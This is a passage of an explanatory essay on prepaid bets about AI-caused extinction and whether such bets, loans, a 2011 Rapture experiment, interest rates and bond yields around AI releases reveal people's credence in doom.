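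One remedy is to put the repayment in a locked account, but then the pessimist gains nothing. Suppose she receives $100 and locks up $200. Until 2030 she has $100 less to spend than if she had never bet. If the world ends, she has gone without that $100. If it survives, the $200 goes to the optimist and she is still $100 down. Ignoring any return on the account, she loses either way, like the man with the two election tickets. A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he would do better to donate to PauseAI himself than to lock up twice the sum to get money to it.

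A house avoids part of this problem because the pessimist can live in it while it serves as security. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on Jones's post, pointed out that a pessimist who mortgages her home has both the house and the money until the end. Another commenter doubted that she needed a bet. If she can promise no more than she owns, she could sell what she owns and spend the proceeds, although it is difficult to sell the home she lives in.

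Colbourn looked into using a house he rents out as collateral, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract because it might count as gambling or break mortgage lending rules. He also considered an escrow account, which would tie up his funds, and a cryptocurrency contract, which would need far more collateral than the debt in case prices crashed. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums at stake, though he accepted that strangers might not take his word for it.

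Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, claimed that betting on doom can't be good for the pessimist unless she plans to spend all her money before she has to repay. Colbourn answered that only an "immoral sociopath" would do that. A third commenter thought it could be rational if the end seemed almost certain. A selfish person would care little about damage to her reputation, since she would probably not live to experience it. An altruistic person might spend everything on preventing the catastrophe and worry about repayment only in the unlikely event that it didn't happen.

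This reasoning is much weaker for someone who puts the chance of survival at 50%, because they also have to plan for surviving. Colbourn said he meant to hold about half his money for the long term because he thought his chance of getting past the next five years was about even. Prepaid bets are therefore hardest to arrange with the most confident pessimists.

The bettors also had to allow for ordinary death. If a pessimist's death cancelled her debt, a 10% chance of dying from illness or accident before 2030 would lower her break-even credence from 50% to 44%, with no change in her view of AI. Under Yudkowsky's contract, his main heir takes on the debt if that person inherits more than $200 from him, and Caplan's heirs inherit Caplan's claim. For sums this small, forgetting the bet may be a bigger risk than death. A reader of Caplan's post thought the most important question was whether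 the parties or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

Donations make some of this easier. Grilo was used to giving away several thousand dollars a year, so paying PauseAI felt much like another large donation, and he thought Colbourn's altruism made repayment more likely. PauseAI could also use the money at once, so Colbourn didn't need time to enjoy it.

But a donation makes his acceptance harder to interpret. Colbourn thought that money for PauseAI was worth far more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2028. If he values €1 now as much as €2 later, the €10,000 is worth the €20,000 he might have to repay, and he breaks even at a credence of zero. He would hardly value PauseAI so highly if he thought the risk was zero, but he might well if he thought it was 10%.

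### Betting to make a point

Yudkowsky said he made his bet with Caplan to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, on Donald Trump's election and on the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive. The contract required Caplan to mention this reason in his announcement. Yudkowsky presented the reason as humor and warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the risk. The bet is therefore poor evidence that he put the chance of the world ending above 50%.

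Colbourn was serious about the bet, but he said his main motive was to signal his belief by staking money on it. He hoped the attention would persuade at least one more person to take the near-term risk as seriously as he did. He would rather have bet against an effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance faster, than against Grilo, who came from his own community. He also denied that he was making a financial sacrifice, since he expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived.

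Publicity has a simple effect on the formula. If the attention is worth B dollars to the pessimist, she breaks even at

p = 1 − (S + B)/R.

In the 2026 bet, attention worth $150 to Colbourn would have lowered his break-even credence from 50% to 20%. One commenter on Grilo's post thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgement about the facts if the bettor expects to lose money and hopes the publicity will make up for it. Another agreed that such signalling makes bets a worse guide to what people believe. The economist Scott Sumner, by contrast, commented on the 2017 bet that it was fine if two prominent intellectuals wanted to go on record with their predictions in a way people would notice, but that otherwise the bet was just a loan.

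Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Colbourn is at least a partial exception. He had bet repeatedly and already had a loan secured on cryptocurrency, but he said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income.

Larger stakes would make publicity matter less, because attention worth $150 would barely change the terms of a €10,000 bet. Colbourn argued for a substantial sum, since a small bet would add little to the one Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made. But a larger sum also gives the pessimist more to gain by defaulting and the optimist more to lose. Before Grilo's bet, Colbourn had offered for about a year to take bets of up to $250,000 on similar terms, and had found one taker, for about $30. After it, several people expressed interest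 in betting large sums. Colbourn reported that he was talking to a couple of them, but that guaranteeing the repayment was "proving quite a difficult one".

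## The objection that a prepaid bet is only a loan

Scott Sumner's remark that the 2017 bet was otherwise just a loan raises a more basic problem than default. Someone who takes $100 now and pays back $200 in 2030 is doing what a borrower does. If a bank would lend her the $100 on better terms, it is hard to see why she should bet, or what anyone would learn about her beliefs if she did.

### A bank can't collect after extinction either

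iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* takes the case of a pessimist who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years. A loan of $100 at 7.18% a year, with all the interest left until the end, has exactly the same payments. Some lenders already offer something close to this, called a balloon loan.

Extinction would cancel a debt to the bank just as it would cancel a debt to Caplan, so the two contracts differ only in what she owes if humanity survives. Suppose that in 2017 a bank would have lent her $100 until 2030 at 4% above inflation. She would owe the bank about $167 in 2017 dollars, compared with $200 to Caplan. If she wants the money, she should borrow it from the bank whether she thinks extinction is 99% likely or 1% likely, though her credence may affect how much she wants to borrow.

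The optimist's side has the same problem. Caplan wrote that he saw the 2017 bet as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate, which is measured after inflation, he could double his $100 by 2030 without betting. He was comparing the bet with another investment, which would also be worthless if the world ended, so an optimist who would otherwise have saved the money could accept these terms even with a 90% credence in extinction. Grilo made the same comparison before he paid Colbourn, using a global share fund that he expected to return 5% a year after inflation.

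Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI sooner than many of his colleagues, ran into the objection when he looked for ways to bet on his view. A commenter on Kokotajlo (2020), *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, replied that someone making such a bet just wants money now, rather than later, more than other people do. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he wanted knowledge and help, not money. A user in *Betting on bad futures* concluded that if borrowing is a bet that the world will end and lending is a bet that it won't, the world already has a mainstream prediction market.

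### Subtracting the interest

We can answer part of the objection by separating ordinary interest from the rest of the repayment. Let r be the yearly real rate at which the pessimist would be just willing to exchange money now for money later if she were certain that humanity would survive. Without any risk of extinction, she would think it fair to repay S(1 + r)^T after T years. She has promised R instead, and expects to pay it with probability 1 − p. She breaks even when (1 − p)R equals S(1 + r)^T, so

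p = 1 − S(1 + r)^T/R.

If r is zero, this is the uncorrected formula. If R is no more than the ordinary repayment, p is zero or less, and she could accept without expecting any catastrophe.

The yearly version is easier to compare with interest rates. If the hazard rate h is constant, humanity survives T years with probability e^(−hT). With interest compounded continuously, she breaks even at

h = ln(R/S)/T − r.

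The first term is the yearly return that the bet pays the optimist. Subtracting ordinary interest leaves the extra return that compensates him for the chance of extinction. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, and the chance over a full year is 1 − e^(−h), which is slightly lower.)

Caplan stood to double his money in both of his bets, but the correction affects them very differently.

| | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
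|---|---|---|
| Time until repayment | 13 years | 3.7 years |
| Yearly return above inflation | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| Break-even credence if r is 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even credence if r is 2% | 35% | 46% |
| Break-even credence if r is 5% | 6% | 40% |
| Break-even credence if r is 10% | below zero | 29% |
| Break-even hazard rate if r is 2% | 3.3% | 16.7% |

At 2% annual interest, $100 grows to about $129 over 13 years. So if the pessimist's credence in extinction is below 35%, much of the $200 repayment in the 2017 bet is ordinary interest or compensation for something other than extinction. At 10%, $100 would grow to about $345, so someone who normally borrows at that rate should take Caplan's terms even if she is sure the world will survive.

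Interest has much less time to accumulate over 3.7 years. Raising r from 2% to 3% lowers the break-even credence by only two percentage points on the 2026 terms, compared with about eight or nine on the 2017 terms. An observer who is unsure of the right rate can therefore learn more from the later bet.

Steeper odds also make the break-even credence less sensitive to the interest rate. If the 2017 bet had required Yudkowsky to repay ten times what he received, the break-even credence would have been 87% at a real interest rate of 2% and 81% at 5%. For the actual bet, it is 35% at 2% and 6% at 5%.

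But a short bet covers only the next few years. The forecaster who gives AI a 15% chance of causing human extinction this century has a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year if she spreads that risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026. A prepaid bet that she considered fair would pay the optimist only about 0.2 percentage points a year more than ordinary interest. Interest rates vary between borrowers by far more than that, so we would learn almost nothing from the bet about a credence like hers.

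The risk of default can make it hard to infer beliefs from the bet even when the interest rate is known. If r is 2% and the chance of repayment is 65%, the optimist's break-even credence on the 2017 terms is about zero. An optimist who thought Yudkowsky was less than 65% likely to repay should therefore have turned the bet down even if he saw no risk from AI.

A prepaid bet can come close to a plain loan. On Econlib, Jones's terms for a pessimist with collateral were that she repay $2 after 12 years for each $1 she received. He described the repayment as the normal rate of return "plus a little extra". If the normal return is 5% above inflation and the $2 is in constant dollars, $1 grows to $1.80. The extra is then 20 cents, and she breaks even if her credence in the disaster she predicts is only 10%.

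### What banks won't lend

The objection assumes that the pessimist can get a loan that, like the bet, requires no payment until the end of its term. Ordinary loans require instalments, which is a serious drawback for someone who doubts that the world will last until the final one. If she borrows $10,000 for four years at 10%, she pays about $254 a month. If the world ends after two years, she will have paid about $6,100, whereas she would have paid nothing on a prepaid bet due after four years.

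Balloon loans avoid this, but the lender gets nothing if the borrower is insolvent on the final date. According to iter.ca, most balloon loans are therefore mortgages secured on land, and fewer banks have offered them since these loans contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

Collateral is also less useful to a pessimist than to most borrowers, unless it is her own home. If she locks up $150 of cryptocurrency to borrow $100, she has $50 less to spend before the end than if she had sold the cryptocurrency. The loan makes sense if she wants to keep the investment in case humanity survives, but it doesn't let her spend more than she already owns.

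Before Colbourn bet, a commenter named Jason suggested in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that Colbourn borrow against his rental property. Colbourn replied that he had already tried to get a mortgage on it and failed because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

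Even so, that loan looks cheaper than the bet. Over the life of the bet, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 at 10% interest and about €16,700 at 15%, while Colbourn promised Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Stein-Perlman guessed that a loan would cost about €15,000 to repay, called the bet a bad one for this reason, and said the real market for it was four-year personal loans.

Colbourn's wish for publicity can explain why he chose the more expensive contract, and so can the risk of losing his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell. His pessimism can't explain the choice, because extinction would have cancelled the debt under either contract.

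Grilo gave the best answer to the claim that a cheaper loan makes a bet pointless. A pessimist should borrow from banks until another loan would be no better than the available bets, and then get money from both. If she turns down a beneficial bet because a bank loan is cheaper, she should borrow more from the bank.

This explains why a rational pessimist might take Caplan's terms, but it makes those terms harder to interpret. Once she has used up her low-interest credit, she might pay 20% above inflation to borrow another dollar even if she were certain of survival. With r at 20%, the break-even credence on the 2026 terms falls to about 2%. An observer who used a government's borrowing rate of 2% would conclude that her credence was at least 46%. The observer should use her own rate, but the terms of the bet don't reveal it.

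### Asking for help instead of money

Kokotajlo wanted things that banks don't lend. He suggested three trades with people who expected AGI later than he did:

- He would pay them now if they promised to admit publicly that he had been right, should they later move substantially toward his view, and to give him a platform.
- He would pay them to discuss the question with him for two hours on the record, with a coupon for a second conversation.
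- They would spend a share of their working hours on projects of his choosing for five years, and he would then spend the same share of his own hours on theirs for the rest of his life.

The third trade is a prepaid bet in labor. If he worked for another 30 years after the first five, he would give back six hours for every hour he received. If every hour were equally valuable, he would break even at a credence of 83% that the catastrophe would come after the first five years and before he had given back any work. He couldn't get better terms from a bank, because banks don't lend other people's research time.

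But some hours are worth more than others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected AGI later, turned down the third trade. He thought he would probably achieve 10 to 100 times less on projects that didn't excite him. If the hours Kokotajlo received were worth only a tenth as much as those he gave back, his break-even credence would rise from 83% to 98%. But he might accept with a much lower credence if he thought the work could help prevent a catastrophe. Trading labor removes the bank's interest rate, but an observer still has to guess how much each side values the work.

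The other two trades were little better. Shah would have sold his time for $1,000 an hour, or $4,000 for both conversations, but he was also willing to talk for free once he was less busy, because he thought AI safety researchers should understand one another. Kokotajlo himself saw that the person who had promised the admission would also decide whether it was due, and would have a reason to decide that it wasn't.

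### Pessimists who don't borrow

If loans are bets on the end of the world, people who expect the end should have large debts. Caplan uses this reasoning to charge that pessimists who don't borrow heavily aren't taking their own view seriously. A reader of Jones's post had asked in 2012 why survivalists don't take out large balloon mortgages on remote rural land, and whether they were hedging their bets.

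*You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on LessWrong, repeats a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom that makes the charge look reasonable. A computer science professor told a festival audience there was about a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years or so. Afterwards, Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

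How much a pessimist should borrow depends heavily on her credence. Suppose she expects to earn $200,000 over the next four years and the same over the four after that. She can borrow at $1.40 repaid for each $1, or about 9% a year after inflation, and repays the debt from the second period's income. Extinction, if it happens, comes between the two periods. Each extra dollar also matters less to her the more she already spends. (The figures assume that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending.)

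| Credence in extinction | Best amount to borrow | Left to spend after repayment if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | nothing | $200,000 |
| 50% | about $29,000 | $160,000 |
| 99% | about $139,000 | about $5,000 |

If her credence is below about 29%, she shouldn't borrow at all. At 50% she should borrow, but not as much as Caplan has in mind, because she has an even chance of having to repay the debt. Massive borrowing makes sense only if she is nearly certain. So his charge has some force against Bloom's professor, less against someone like Colbourn, and none against a forecaster who gives extinction a 15% chance over the whole century.

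A pessimist can also lose the bet by getting only the timing wrong. The essay describes one who bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030 and loses because the world ends in 2032. So someone nearly certain that AI will eventually destroy humanity may still have good reason not to take on a debt due in four years.

A commenter on the essay thought saving could be sensible even at very high credences. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, only plans for the other 5% matter, and in that case retirement savings will be useful. This argument works for an overnight catastrophe because there is no time to spend the money first. Someone who expects the end in several years has to weigh those years against the 5%, and it would be odd for her to save as much as everyone else. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) similarly recommends, on less extreme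 assumptions, that people worried about AI go on living a normal life, partly in case the future turns out to be normal.

Some people adjust their saving without giving it up. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving for retirement, but spending more freely and throwing more parties. Even a pension contribution may be weak evidence of what someone expects. A commenter in *No one in my org puts money in their pension* noted that American savers can often withdraw their contributions to one common type of account before retirement, so the money is less locked up than it sounds.

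A pessimist also needs something to spend the loan on. Caplan imagines her using it to enjoy her final years, but she may already have most of what she wants from them, and Kokotajlo thought he couldn't easily buy what he wanted. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, people who learn that they are dying change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs. This is a reason not to infer from someone's ordinary spending that she doesn't expect extinction. The comparison isn't exact, because someone who expects extinction has no reason to save for heirs, as a dying parent might.

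An altruistic pessimist, by contrast, can always give the money to people working to prevent the catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who thinks financial markets are wrong to ignore short AI timelines can borrow cheaply today and put the money to use. If she believes that prevention work is effective and can get a cheap loan, she will find it harder to explain why she hasn't taken one.

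She may have duties that stop her from borrowing. If humanity survives, her children will share the cost of her debts, and the essayist imagines telling his newborn son on his 18th birthday that there is no present because nobody expected to last this long. Colbourn objected more broadly to reckless borrowing. He wouldn't run up debts he couldn't repay even if he thought doom more than 90% likely, because he blamed the danger from AI on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain. His objection doesn't rule out a debt she could repay, and she could repay even the loan in the last row of the table, though it would leave her only about $5,000 to live on for four years.

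Reputation matters most to people trying to persuade others. In the essay, a sceptic asks a pessimist whether she saves for retirement and says he can't take her seriously if she does. She replies that she has spent her pension on a debauched farewell tour and a bunker full of tinned food, and he backs away. When Kokotajlo was looking for trades, one commenter mentioned that he could take out loans to pay people to work on AI safety, then added that this sounded "pretty crazy". A pessimist who wants to influence a government or a funder could reasonably decide that living conventionally would help her cause more than a loan. This reply is weaker for private debts such as a mortgage, which a sceptic would not normally see.

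Given these replies, failure to borrow is weak evidence of disbelief in most cases. It would be stronger evidence in the case of Bloom's professor, because at 99% within ten years, even a modest opportunity to spend money sooner should appeal to him. If he hasn't changed his finances and can't say why, it is reasonable to doubt that his credence is that high.

Heavy borrowing would not prove that someone believes in AI doom either. As *You can't really bet on doom* points out, some people care much more about the present than the future, or are simply bad at saving. They might take $100 now and owe $200 in 2030 without having any opinion about AI.

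## Whether belief can be separated from impatience

An observer could separate a pessimist's belief from her impatience by comparing her with people who are about as impatient but don't expect the world to end. Their choices show roughly how much extra money people want for waiting, and the observer can attribute the rest of the pessimist's preference for money now to her belief. Four economists tried this in May 2011 with people who expected the world to end that month.

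### The Family Radio experiment

Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcasting network Family Radio, predicted from the Bible that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until October 21, when God would destroy it. The network spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the May date. If Camping was right, his followers would have no use for money after May 21, whether or not they were among the saved.

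For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of these followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks. They recruited 27 people outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on May 8 and 15. They dropped two observers who weren't members, as well as a mother and daughter, because the mother broke the rules by approaching her daughter to discuss the task. For comparison, they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but they hold that nobody can know the date.

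Each person saw a page with 50 amounts, from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather receive in four weeks than get $5 that day. Coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count. If so, the researchers drew one of 50 balls, each marked with one of the amounts. Anyone who had circled the amount drawn received a check for it that they could cash four weeks later. Everyone else received a $5 check that they could cash immediately.

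This procedure rewards honest answers. Someone who would wait for $50, but circles only amounts above $100 to seem devout, gets only $5 if the $50 ball is drawn. Someone who would rather have $5 now than $10 later, but circles $10 anyway, may have to wait for the $10. The smallest amount a person circles is therefore the least she would accept for waiting.

The median Adventist wanted $7, and the average was about $20. Only one of the 23 Family Radio followers would take less than $500, and that person wanted $200.

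### Using the Adventists to measure impatience

Let p be a person's credence that the world ends within the four weeks, and let δ be what a dollar in four weeks is worth to her today if she is sure the world will survive. If V is the least she would accept for waiting, then

5 = δ(1 − p)V.

Her answer gives V, but V reveals only the product of δ and 1 − p. A very impatient sceptic and a patient believer can give the same answer. (This is the interest-corrected formula for a prepaid bet again, with δ in place of the interest.)

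Augenblick and colleagues took δ from the Adventists, on the assumption that the two groups were equally impatient. The median Adventist's $7 gives a δ of 5/7, or about 0.71, which is within the range that laboratory studies usually find. The median follower's $500 then gives

p = 1 − 5/(0.714 × 500) = 98.6%.

The estimate of the followers' credence barely depends on how patient the Adventists are. If we use the Adventists' average of $20 instead of their median, δ falls to 0.25, but the followers' credence is still 96%. Impatience alone could explain the refusal of $500 only if a follower valued a dollar in four weeks at no more than a cent today.

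The true figure may be higher than 98.6%, because the offers stopped at $500. A follower who would also have refused $5,000 would have a credence of at least 99.86%. The researchers wanted to offer larger sums, but their ethics board's rules prohibited amounts that might seem coercive. The formula also assumes that people don't mind risk. If a follower does mind risk and has more than $500, the same refusal implies an even stronger belief.

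### Whether the followers meant it

The researchers concluded that the belief was sincere. People often exaggerate their faith in front of others, but these followers chose in private and gave up real money. A person willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted. Several followers also said they had been making similar decisions outside the experiment, and the press was reporting that believers had emptied bank accounts and wound down businesses.

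The comparison group makes two other explanations less likely. If the page of circles had confused people, or if they had doubted that the checks would clear, the Adventists should have asked for strange sums too. Camping's followers may still have trusted outside researchers less than the Adventists did.

It is harder to rule out that a follower refused the $500 because circling it felt like a lapse of faith. Answering in private doesn't remove this motive, since she would presumably think God could see the page. The economists' own theory is similar. They suppose that people partly choose what to believe, because they expect salvation as a reward for complete faith, and then act consistently with that belief. On this account the 98.6% is her sincere credence, but it may be much higher than the one she would have reached from the evidence.

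If people choose beliefs in this way, some should waver when keeping their faith costs them more money. To test this, the researchers gave some people a 50% chance that their choice would count and others a chance of about 6%. If the world survived, refusing to wait cost a follower about $37 on average in the first group and $5 in the second. The followers' answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the published version, Augenblick and colleagues (2016) describe the beliefs as "extreme, sincere" and unresponsive to price. But with 23 people split between the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a few who wavered. The sample may also have lacked the strictest believers, because some people refused to take part, saying it resembled gambling or Sunday work.

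### Credences between 0 and 1

Almost everyone in the experiment was either sure of the date or thought nothing of it. The method is much less useful for people in between. Someone as impatient as the median Adventist would accept $7/(1 − p), which gives the following amounts:

| Credence that the world ends within four weeks | Least she would accept for waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7.00 |
| 15% | $8.24 |
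| 50% | $14.00 |
| 90% | $70.00 |
| 98.6% | $500.00 |

A credence of 15% adds only $1.24 to the amount a person asks for. People's impatience varies by far more than that, as we can see from the gap between the Adventists' median and their average. If an Adventist wanted $20 simply because she hated waiting, the formula would give her a 65% credence that the world was about to end. A much larger study might detect an average difference of $1.24 between two groups, but we still couldn't use it to work out each person's credence.

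The date was also unusually close. Even though the Adventists gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, spreading that chance evenly over 40 years would add less than one cent to the $7. For the forecaster who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction this century, the increase would be about a tenth of a cent. Researchers could ask about a wait of 20 years instead of four weeks, but then any error in their estimate of impatience would compound over those 20 years.

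Events after May 21 suggest a further limit of the experiment. Like a prepaid bet, it measured followers' confidence in the date rather than in the doctrine as a whole. Within hours of the deadline, the moderator of an online forum for Family Radio followers posted a 6,600-word essay proposing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed, someone pointed out that the essay had ignored daylight saving time. New deadlines kept appearing until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. Followers who had assigned the date a probability of at least 98.6% kept most of the doctrine after the date failed.

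### Extinction risk in interest rates

Bond markets cover much longer periods than four weeks, and investors have trillions of dollars at stake in them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that these markets already contain evidence about AI. An investor who expects to be dead in 20 years has little reason to buy a 30-year bond. Neither does one who expects AI to make her very rich, since she would rather spend more now, while she is poorer. If enough investors thought either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

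The argument rests on an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring belief with bets. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it is

r = ρ + h + σg.

- r is the yearly real interest rate over some period.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting even if nothing else will change.
- h is the hazard rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, as it would to the return on a prepaid bet.
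- g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls. If σ is 1, each extra point of growth adds a point to the interest rate.

Chow and colleagues use 1% for impatience and 1 for σ. With ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. Real rates in their data have never gone above 5%.

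Now suppose the rate does rise, from 3% to 6%. An observer who knew nothing else could explain this in several ways:

| | Impatience | Hazard rate | Growth (σ = 1) | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Investors fear extinction | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Investors expect abundance | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| Investors are more impatient | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |

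A hazard rate of 3% a year amounts to a 59% chance of extinction over 30 years. So the same interest rate could come from investors who think humanity will probably die out within 30 years or from investors who have never considered the possibility. Family Radio's followers could be compared with Adventists, but there is no second bond market whose investors are equally impatient and have never heard of AI.

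Chow and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a fuller model. AI could arrive in any year, with probabilities based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Its arrival had a 15% chance of causing extinction (a figure from the Future Fund) and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without AI. When they varied the chance of extinction, the rate was 5.8% if AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone.

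The gap is so small because savings lose nearly all their value in both cases. A bond is worth nothing to a buyer who dies before it pays out. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times richer, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar would matter to them only a fourteenth as much.

### What low rates rule out

If the theory is right, a low interest rate is more informative than a high one, because it is evidence against both doom and abundance. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have raised that rate by 6.5 percentage points. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. Either AI was further away than many researchers thought, or the market was badly wrong.

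This is good evidence about extreme views. If investors had agreed with Bloom's professor, who gave extinction 99% within ten years, the hazard rate alone would have added about 46 points to the ten-year rate. But the forecaster's 15% credence for the century would add only 0.2 points, and the 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more likely causes of that rise than AI. Nobody could detect a 0.2-point effect among movements that large, even if every investor shared the forecaster's view.

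The evidence for the theory is also stronger for growth than for extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries to show that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. They couldn't do the same for extinction because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed, so they cite studies of individuals instead. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives there. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but don't show that this would move interest rates.

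Fear of a lesser catastrophe may have the opposite effect. Someone who expects a war or a collapse that she might survive has a reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. So if some investors fear extinction and others fear a survivable disaster, their effects on the bond market could partly cancel out.

The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, compares medium-term real rates with both expected and actual growth across countries, and again finds that they rise together. It also allows for the possibility, left out of the simple equation, that people may save more as a precaution if AI makes the future more uncertain. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March 31, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth hadn't shown up in interest rates.

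### Whether investors could profit in time

People trust market prices largely because traders can make money by correcting them. Suppose a trader thinks that investors are ignoring AI and that long-term real rates should be three percentage points higher. Bond prices fall when rates rise, so she can bet against long-term government bonds. Chow and colleagues mention a fund of such bonds that would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose that much.

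However, she makes this money only if other investors come to share her view while she is alive to spend it. If a misaligned AI kills everyone overnight, bond prices never fall and she gains nothing by being right, as with the doomsday ticket. A trader who foresees this won't make the bet, so prices could stay wrong until the catastrophe.

Chow and colleagues reply that this story holds only if the takeover is very sudden and investors miss every warning sign before it. If AI becomes visibly more dangerous over several years, the trader can sell at a profit when others start to worry. This is a reasonable answer for gradual scenarios, but many of the people most worried about extinction expect something closer to a sudden takeover, and theirs are the trades that would have to move the price.

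Chow and colleagues' other reply is that borrowing makes sense for a pessimist whether or not the market ever comes to agree with her. This gives her a reason to borrow, but it doesn't show that her borrowing would correct the price. A trader who spots an ordinary mistake can raise other people's money and bet until the price moves. A pessimist can borrow only what lenders think she will repay, and she may not want very much. The woman in the earlier example would borrow only about $29,000 at a credence of 50%. Chow and colleagues say that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. So unless pessimists own a large share of the world's wealth, interest rates mostly reflect what everyone else believes.

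### Growth that doesn't raise rates

Other critics accept that investors can profit but question whether rapid growth would raise interest rates at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth may bring new things to buy as well as more of what people already buy. If it brought only more of the same, a rich person would have little use for another dollar. But someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds decades of healthy life has an excellent reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be. Chow and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper that real rates can stay flat or fall in models with a growing variety of goods.

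The economist Caleb Maresca has built models in which AI moves interest rates in opposite directions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the AI systems that replace workers. Competition for that control raises interest rates substantially before the AI arrives, so a high rate could reflect this competition rather than fear or ordinary optimism. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the return on safe assets falls to almost zero. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky investments such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds miss those gains and may lose wages too, so they save more, which lowers the return.

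If the second model is right, low rates aren't evidence against abundance. They could still be evidence against extinction, because extinction would leave shareholders no better off than anyone else. But if investors have both worries, almost any rate is possible.

### Bond yields around AI releases

We can look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, rather than at whether they are high or low. Impatience probably doesn't change much from one week to the next, so looking at changes removes it from the equation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

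Yields fell around model releases, although the simple theory predicts that news of faster progress should raise them, whether investors hope for abundance or fear extinction. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after the release. It often began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

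Many other things move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated their calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. A result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time, using a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and allowing for the number of bonds they tested. In a second test, which shifts the bond data in time, the figure was 8%. With a 30-day window, the figures were 13% and 15%. On its own, this evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, especially since more than half of the releases came in 2025 and their windows overlap.

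The result is stronger once they separate the releases by whether the expected date of general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. The date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, where the chance figures for the shorter window were 0.7% and 3%, and showed no significant change around the 13. Investors who were ignoring AI would probably not react this way.

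What investors believed is much less clear. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi tried, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors in 2022 would have had to put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9% or more. That is hard to reconcile with the low real rates that Chow and colleagues described at the time.

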